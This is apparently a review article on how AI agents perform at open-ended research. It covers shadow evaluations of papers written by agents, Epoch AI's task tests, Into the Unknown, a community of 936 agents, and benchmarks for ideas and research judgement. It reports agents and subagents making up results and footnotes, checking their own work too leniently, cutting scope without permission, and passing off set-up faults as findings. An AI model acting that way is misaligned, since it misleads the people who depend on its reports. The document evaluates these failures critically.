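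Both authors were also impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent even made a minor discovery about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect, and Africa knew of no public paper with that result.

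The team found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents began with more attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. When a replication on a second model seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative result, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Subagents misreported or made up results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

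This is a surprisingly good record for Opus 4.8, given that none of its 15 submissions in *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity check. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because that check requires a submission to satisfy every item on a long list, including a match between paper and code, whereas Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate deception. The instruction to double-check may also have helped. But two clean runs are a poor basis for trusting an agent's reports in general.

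### Five failures in the logs

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. The team sorted the failures into five types: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift.

The agents showed poor judgement early on. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The team had seen the same habit in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by forbidding the agent to start writing before hour 48, but a subagent could waive this rule by declaring the exploration sufficient. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches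 within 14 hours, using tests too small to show that an approach doesn't work. It had started with its most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas this quickly left it with the weakest.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections before the authors did, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less, where a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or looked at the question differently. Africa observed that the hypotheses in the Personas run "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The one exception came late, when the Personas agent, given an extra 24 hours, risked a nine-hour test of a new method. The test failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

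A researcher with no new ideas can still discard the work and start exploring again. The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither restarted its project. They could have used subagents for this, since a subagent can start without any memory of the failed attempts, but they hardly ever did, even though they used subagents constantly for other jobs. The TabPFN agent had more than 100 hours left when it ran out of approaches, and it used them to write a paper arguing that what it had failed to build was impossible.

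The agents also left money and time unused. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human text how much work fits into an hour, even though an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

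Instruction drift means the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so over several days the scaffold has to keep compressing earlier text, and rules can get lost. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review. Each agent had one credit, worth $60, for the best AI reviewing tool available to it, and one agent never used its credit. The Personas paper had no plots in its main text, while the authors' own paper had 15 visualisations.

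The five categories overlap a lot. The TabPFN agent's 14 hours of rejecting approaches could count as poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a failure to backtrack, depending on the reader of the log. The categories are better read as descriptions of a few connected mistakes than as five separate defects that a developer could fix one at a time.

### What the coauthors had predicted

Before anyone saw results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would do. The collaborators knew how the scaffold worked but didn't know the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would get at least a weak accept, though one person said 95%. Their median estimate for a more modest success, such as a novel and defensible answer in a paper that still wasn't acceptable, was 60%.

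| Prediction | Collaborators who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | It did |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | Only the OpenClaw bug needed a person |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | The team found no sign of it |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Both papers did |
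| The agent misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Subagents did, but the main agent corrected them |

People who work on AI research and evaluation thus underestimated the agents' engineering and honesty, but most correctly expected shortcuts. Seven of the twelve had also named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure. This fits the result, but it also means the people interpreting the logs already had an idea of what they would find.

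### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check that OpenClaw wasn't the cause, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time limit and $3,000 budget. This time, whenever the agent stopped early, a loop had another instance of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

The paper again made no novel contribution, relied on experiments that were too small, and ended in a negative result. Its figures were misformatted and it had no appendices. The agent improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect by finding and using a dataset in which the change was real, whereas the earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and didn't invent a positive finding.

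In the rerun, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, whereas Opus 4.8 had left money unspent. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor awareness of resources. But the rerun's scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped, which makes it much harder to leave money unspent and may explain at least part of the difference. The rerun is also weaker evidence than the main runs, because the team published author reviews only for the two Opus 4.8 papers.

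Earlier pilot runs suggest that more reasoning leads to better papers but doesn't remove the main failures. With Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the agents failed in the same ways and also skimmed the literature, wrote much worse, and finished within a few days. The team didn't think these papers were worth sending to the authors.

Kirgis and colleagues planned to continue with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results from those runs appear to be public as of early December 2026. Other tests cover newer models. GPT-6 Astra took part in *Into the Unknown*, where no submission met all the conditions the scientists had set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The difficulty therefore persists in models newer than Opus 4.8, but these tests use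 other tasks and can't show whether Africa would give a current model a 2 or a 4.

### Objections to the method

The graders weren't blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and both were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa's review includes a side comment, which he said he wouldn't put in a real review, that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could therefore lose marks for taking a good route that differs from the graders' own.

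Bias probably didn't matter much in these two cases. Any reviewer could see that a paper was over the page limit, and concluding "impossible" from a few failed signals is a mistake on any view of the subject. The AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, raised many of the same problems. The team has released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the papers, though at publication it was withholding the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the authors' own paper wasn't public yet. Bias would be a much bigger problem with a borderline paper, and better agents will presumably write more of those.

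With only two questions, both about machine learning, the study can show that these failures happen but not how often.

The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result, but they reply that a human researcher might have turned back much earlier, while there was still time to try something else. That answers the complaint about backtracking but not the one about the overblown conclusion, since an agent that was free to stop might never have written that no detector could exist.

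Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, thinks the scaffold gave the agents too few guardrails. In 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, he argues that a more restrictive scaffold, like the one his team built, would easily have solved some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor replies in the same story that his team tried to give the AI a fair chance and even extended the deadline.

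Lu is surely right about some of the failures. A few lines of code can enforce a page limit, or make an agent explore for 48 hours without letting a subagent waive the rule. It's harder to see what code would make the agent choose better data or notice that its measure is circular. The AI Scientist moves through fixed stages, and its own team judged none of the three papers it submitted good enough for a main conference. Those papers came from older models, though, so nobody has really tested Lu's proposal. After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the basic problems.

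The OpenClaw bug is less of a concern. The patch reset the session each time the bug appeared, so the agent lost some of its context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, yet both runs failed in much the same way. A similar setup with an older model had also built and released an iPhone app by itself, so OpenClaw can evidently support a long project.

Six days and $3,000 may have been too little for work that took the authors months. The team responds that each agent had only one question from a larger paper, that the authors had helped set the budgets, and that neither agent used up its budget. The last point is true of Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

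Some readers will distrust the result because of who produced it. Kapoor coauthored *AI Snake Oil*, and members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. They disclose this in the paper and recruited collaborators who disagree with them. For future evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan would like the core team to include adversarial collaborators, people who expect the opposite result and help design the test. The scores don't depend much on the team's views, but the list of failure modes might, because people who expect an agent to lack judgement will more readily see that in its log.

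The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity. The paper uses that word, but some of them see errors of reasoning, or what they call epistemic lock-in, where an agent commits to a view and can no longer use evidence against it. The agents' first hypotheses were good, which counts against a general lack of ideas. Handing the question to a fresh agent every day or two might help a lot if lock-in is the cause, but if the agents run out of ideas, a fresh one will get stuck too. This would be fairly easy to test, since the scaffold already lets an agent start subagents with no memory of earlier attempts.

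Finally, AI research may speed up enormously even if agents never learn to do this kind of work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it and appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If AI does half of the work of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

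## Grading agents on open problems and on everyday research work

A shadow evaluation gives a detailed picture of very few papers. Other tests cover many more tasks, but each piece of work gets much less attention from someone who knows the question well.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three parts of his job. He first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written himself, using the same data. After giving it about forty comments over two rounds, he decided he would rather rewrite the result from scratch. The last task was copying an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform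 Substack, which takes him about two hours. The better of the two agents he tried copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and says he could have done much more to improve the results, so the test involved little elicitation. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the task. He expected AI to take longest to manage the article, although he finds writing one much easier than building the website.

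Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham turned this idea into a larger test in October. They gave six leading models 11 tasks from Epoch's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

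*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models by the share of rubric items their work met, where the rubric lists what Epoch would require of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

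The average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping mastered tasks keeps the test useful, but it means the average can stay flat while models get better.

In November, Hong published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the lower contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

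GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in Hong's grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

Hong and colleagues write that each of these tasks would need revision or be rejected if a person had submitted it. They suspect that the models mostly pick up the easier items. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

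Suppose the rubric for a short research report has ten equally weighted items. Eight cover things like using the right data, labelling the axes and linking to sources. The other two cover whether the main finding is correct and whether it answers the question. A report that fails only those two gets 80%, even though it shouldn't be published.

Even if all items mattered equally, a fairly high average could go with almost no finished work. If a model meets each of ten items with probability $q$, and the items are independent, it meets all ten with probability $q^{10}$:

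$$0.65^{10} \approx 0.013, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Real items aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the task will fail several at once. But the calculation still shows why 65% isn't two-thirds of the way to automation, and why the number of finished tasks could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

A failed attempt at a task may still save the user time, depending on how long it takes to find the mistakes. The user has to check all of the work because they don't know which third of the requirements it missed. Ho's article had so many small errors that he didn't think it was worth repairing.

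### A token budget that became a finding

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in Epoch's October test involved the token budget for a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, in which it evaluated other AI models. A token budget limits how much text a model can produce in one run. A reasoning model uses much of its budget on intermediate steps, so it can run out before it reaches an answer.

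GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, even though its own set-up caused them.

A mistake like this can change a result a lot. Suppose the tested models would have got 70% of the questions right with enough room, and the cut-offs struck at random. Counting every blank as a wrong answer gives

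$$0.78 \times 0.70 \approx 0.55,$$

so the setting alone costs the models 15 percentage points. The cut-offs probably wouldn't be random, either. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so more of the blanks would fall there, and the results would seem to show models breaking down as problems get harder. A real limit would produce the same pattern.

A careful researcher would open a few of the blank runs, see that they had hit the limit, and repeat them with a higher one. If the answers then appeared, the finding would no longer hold. A program that scored only whether the code ran and the percentages were right could easily miss this problem, because the 22% figure may be accurate.

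### Open problems from working scientists

The 15 problems in *Into the Unknown* come from ten scientists, nearly all with current or past ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories. Each scientist proposed follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and the proposed direction. It must then produce a follow-up paper with its own code and logs.

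In some directions, the agent must improve a known quantity, for example by getting a method to work with fewer random samples. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and must work out which experiments would show this.

Nobody has pursued these directions yet, so a grader has no correct answer to compare with. The scientists instead stated the conditions any acceptable follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed rubrics from their replies, and the scientists made 112 edits. For the noise question, a grader can check whether the reported figures match the logs, whether the agent followed the required protocol, and whether the experiments support the stated threshold, all without knowing the true tolerance.

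The conditions fall into three groups: integrity (honest reporting), completeness (the required files and records), and sufficiency (the scientist's own standard for the research). A submission is valid only if it meets every condition. One that fails any condition falls short of the scientist's standard, but one that meets them all could still be wrong, so the method is better for identifying bad papers than for confirming good ones.

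The task description also states all the conditions in advance. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to decide for themselves what evidence would convince an expert, but here the scientist had already decided much of that. The agents still failed, even though the problems are less open-ended in this respect.

The agents had no time limit and got eight powerful graphics chips for each of the six problems that needed them. Whenever an agent stopped, the testers relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of rubric items each agent passed, and how many of its 15 papers passed the integrity check or came close to the scientist's standard, meeting at least 90% of its conditions.

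| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Research and deliverables items passed | Papers passing the integrity check | Papers close to the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
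| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

No submission was valid, and only one, from GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete. This result is less bad than it looks, because 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, and the required items include some that a good scientist might also forget, such as a timestamped plan written before the main runs. No human has attempted these follow-ups, so there is no human score for comparison.

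Many submissions had problems other than missing paperwork. The analysis or explanation was inadequate in 104 submissions, and 83 missed the scientific targets. Even with the 90% mark, the best agent came close to the scientist's standard on only four of the 15 problems.

GPT-6 Astra came top, but it graded all the submissions, including its own, so another grader needs to confirm its lead. A bias towards its own work would have raised its score, so such a bias is unlikely to explain why none of its papers was valid.

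*Into the Unknown* examined the logs of 64 submissions to find out why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included only one setting. The agent then built a completion checker from that program's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the four experiments at the other setting had never started. Later reviews relied on the same checker, so they also missed the gap.

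In 34 of the logs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when fitted on 80% of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it would transfer, but wrote the paper anyway.

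*Into the Unknown* faults the agent for abandoning the goal, not for honestly reporting that a method failed, which is good science. The criticism is reasonable here because the agent had no deadline and could have started over with another approach. GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished within about three hours.

In 21 logs, agents reduced the scope of the work without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. It isn't clear that more time would have helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, and an agent's longer runs were no better on average than its shorter ones. However, the agents chose when to stop, so we can't infer what would happen if a scaffold made them keep trying new approaches.

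### A research community of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the experiment. People provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but weren't supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models, and reviewed each other's work.

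The agents were good at checking numbers. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported figures to the output files behind them, and agents that recomputed headline findings from those files reproduced every claim they tested. Some agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When its referees ran out of credit and stopped working, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

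Referees that saw only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

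Agents were even worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluation made a similar mistake. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, a service limited their requests, causing thousands of errors, and they plotted these errors as a "collapse" of AI self-improvement.

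### How few new ideas the agents had

Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' work with human research in two ways. In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching their claims to the evidence, and 0.39 points lower for novelty. Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

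The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted at major conferences.

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

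Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, and didn't offer a solution.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Conferences select papers for being new and for beating earlier methods, while nobody filtered the agent studies that way. The preprints in the first comparison had not all passed such a filter, and the difference in novelty there was small. The agents also got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less reason than a human author to look for a method that beats earlier ones.

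The small gap isn't very reliable either, because it depends on models that judged papers from their text alone. In the same project, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a simple check that compared real text with the same text after its words were scrambled. The share of papers that propose a winning fix is easier to check than a novelty rating, and a difference of 65 points is too large to confidently attribute to selection. Asking agents directly for a new method doesn't solve the problem, since the best attempts in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) achieved only 15% of the gains from a recent human-made training technique.

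### Where the tests agree and what they leave out

Agents in all of these tests did well when they could settle a question by running code or checking a number against a file, and badly when they had to decide what a result meant or whether to start again. This pattern is more convincing because the tests differ a lot in their designs and graders. But most of the agents ran on models from the same few companies, so the pattern is weaker evidence about AI in general than you'd expect from the number of agents.

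The two tests gave different results on honesty. Agents in the 936-agent community reproduced every headline claim they tested, while most submissions in *Into the Unknown* contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The ledger may explain some of this, because an agent that has to link each number to a file has fewer chances to get it wrong. The checks also differed in scope. Recomputing a headline number from a saved file can't show that the experiment behind it was invalid, as the journal's editor discovered. The integrity rubric applied to whole papers, including claims about work the agent never did.

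All of this research took place on computers. *Into the Unknown* accepted only papers whose experiments were computational. One of them concerns X-ray experiments in which an algorithm chooses the next measurement, but the follow-up uses artificial functions and no physical sample. The 936-agent community mostly studied language models, and Epoch's tasks are office work. None of the tests required an agent to notice a spoiled sample or to tell a detector fault from a real signal.

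Physical experiments could well be harder for agents, because agents are best at rerunning code on saved data, which won't show that somebody swapped two test tubes. Failed attempts also take more time. An agent can repeat a short script a hundred times overnight, but if each experiment needs three weeks to grow cells, it can run only about 17 a year, one after another.

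## Testing ideas and research judgement

Most of the tests so far begin after somebody has picked the question. The earliest stages of research are choosing a question and forming hypotheses. These depend on research judgement, the ability to tell which questions, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing. Researchers often call this ability "taste".

A tester can ask experts to rate a model's ideas. Experts know what people in their field have already tried, but they have to rate a plan without knowing how it would turn out. A cheaper method is to compare the model's idea with what published researchers did next. But a paper follows only one of many good ways to continue, so a model would lose marks for having a better idea. A third method is to compare the model's choices with later outcomes, either by running the experiments or by waiting to see how the field develops. This is the most direct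 test of whether the model can choose research that turns out well, but it is slow and expensive.

### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest expert study. The team wrote to the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them. Most were in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. For each paper, a model extracted the puzzle behind the research, some background and the paper's hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

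Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's own willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part. After the team removed careless responses, 5,259 scientists and 25,139 sets of ratings remained.

Models rarely propose null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for instance that a drug doesn't help a group of patients whom everyone expects it to help. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often, including one that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Models without a reasoning step also tended to propose similar hypotheses to one another, while reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors.

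The gap in null hypotheses may partly reflect hindsight. The human authors' hypotheses come from finished papers, and researchers who have already found no effect can write an introduction that predicts none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that human authors had preliminary results that no prompt could give a model. Null hypotheses are also rare, appearing in only 8 of every 1,000 papers, so a model that never proposed one could still resemble human authors in the rest. They matter more than their number suggests because ruling out an expected effect is how scientists find the limits of a theory.

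The second pattern is that willingness to pursue an idea depended on the scientist as well as the idea. Scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was probably true than whether it was novel. In the team's statistical model of willingness to pursue an idea, probability had a weight of 0.31, against 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the models' hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Ratings were lowest in the social sciences, by a small margin.

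Third, models rarely reject an idea. When the team asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the scientists' nine-point scale, nearly all their ratings fell in the upper middle, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and biases like this make AI graders risky. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel in 69% of pairs, while two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only about 61% of the time. At least some of this judgement can therefore be learned from examples.

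The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they didn't rate any human hypotheses for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether a colleague's suggestions would have scored higher. It also tested only one round of suggestions from general-purpose models, and its AI judges date from 2025.

### Whether research agents narrow the range of ideas

A model that produces good individual ideas could still harm a field if everyone who used it got much the same ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for this problem in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. Five scaffolds, each paired with five language models, produced 219,655 ideas.

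To measure breadth, they turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Two texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The breadth of $n$ ideas with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is the average distance between all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr).$$

The agents' ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the same number of human papers from the same areas. A breadth of 0 would mean that all the ideas were identical, so the agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out. They were less spread out with every scaffold and every language model, and in every field except mathematics.

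The ideas were also close to the five papers they started from. Their average distance from those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the five papers, while 90.4% used a new method.

A difference of 7.5% is small, and some of it may come from wording, because embeddings reflect style as well as content and a model tends to write every idea in the same style. The comparison with later papers is also somewhat unfair to the agents, since a human paper may cite one of the five papers for a minor detail while being about something else. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, produced the narrowest ideas.

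The finding about questions and methods seems more important, and a second benchmark supports it. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight published scaffolds 100 tasks, half from workshop announcements and half from open problems in survey articles. Each proposal had to be feasible for a small academic lab with 200 GPU hours and eight weeks. A model scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities. No scaffold averaged more than 1.87 for moving the problem to a new setting that forces a redesign.

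Zhou and colleagues checked their AI judge against reviewers' comments on 600 conference papers. Its scores for the novelty of problems and methods were within one point of the reviewers' on 94% to 97% of papers. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the reviewers' scores averaged about 3, and a judge that always gave a 3 would be within one point on every paper except those scored 1 or 5. The scores matched exactly on only 43% to 58% of papers, and agreement was lower still on new settings, where the scaffolds did worst.

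These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as human ones, because that study compared hypotheses about a single puzzle, while these results compare ideas across a whole area. Bao and colleagues suggest another explanation for any narrowing in science itself, which is that scientists may keep picking the probable and familiar ideas even when models offer a varied list. If so, more varied models would help only a little.

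### Letting models choose what to read

Most tests of idea generation give the model a reading list, though a researcher normally decides what to read. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models with and without a reading list on 40 narrow research topics. In one condition, the model received a selected set of titles and abstracts. In the other, it received only the topic's name and a search tool it could use up to ten times. In both conditions, the model wrote a hypothesis of 80 to 150 words, and three AI judges scored it from 1 to 10 after looking up earlier work on the same idea.

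Searching for their own reading helped strong models and hurt weak ones. Among the 28 models in the main analysis, the quarter with the best scores on the reading-list version gained 0.76 points on average, while the bottom quarter lost 0.18. The benefit came mostly from the feasibility of the ideas, which rose by 1.21 points, and from clearer and more specific writing. Originality didn't measurably change, but this result is the least certain because Mo and colleagues say their checks against human ratings support the originality score least.

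They also tested whether the models had simply found better papers, by giving each model a ready-made list of the papers its own search had turned up. This raised the score by only 0.08 points over the original list, a difference that could be due to chance, and the full search process added another 0.26. So most of the gain came from the process, perhaps because a model that searches can revise an idea after finding that somebody has already tried it. The extra turns also gave the model more time to think, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

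The test set-up matters a lot when judging a claim that models have poor ideas. The eight strongest models scored within 0.39 points of each other when given a fixed reading list, but their scores spanned 1.39 points when they did their own searches. A test with a fixed list can therefore underestimate the best models and hide the differences between them.

### Forecasting results and picking the best experiment

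A researcher with good judgement should be able to tell which experiments are worth running before seeing the results. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven new papers on language processing. Working either as a single researcher or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and then ranked the five experiments. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

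Of the 415 proposals, 194 passed the audits and novelty checks as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Of the completed experiments, about two-thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment.

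Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower forecasting scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often results passed on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments did about as well, so the agents' reading and planning gave them no measurable advantage in predicting their own experiments.

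The agents' rankings were even less useful. An agent's top choice matched the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent wrote down first worked almost as well, trailing by 3 percentage points, with an error range of −8 to 15 points. Agents usually wrote down the obvious experiments first, and they ranked the first one highest in 47% of cases.

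No humans did the task, so nobody knows whether a good researcher would have ranked the experiments better. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of how they ranked it, so they had little reason to think hard about the order.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, tested judgement on a larger scale by comparing models' answers with how the field later developed. The 500 tasks include predicting which of several research directions will gain momentum and identifying what is holding back an area. The models could read only papers published before a cutoff date in late 2025, and the team scored the answers against later papers.

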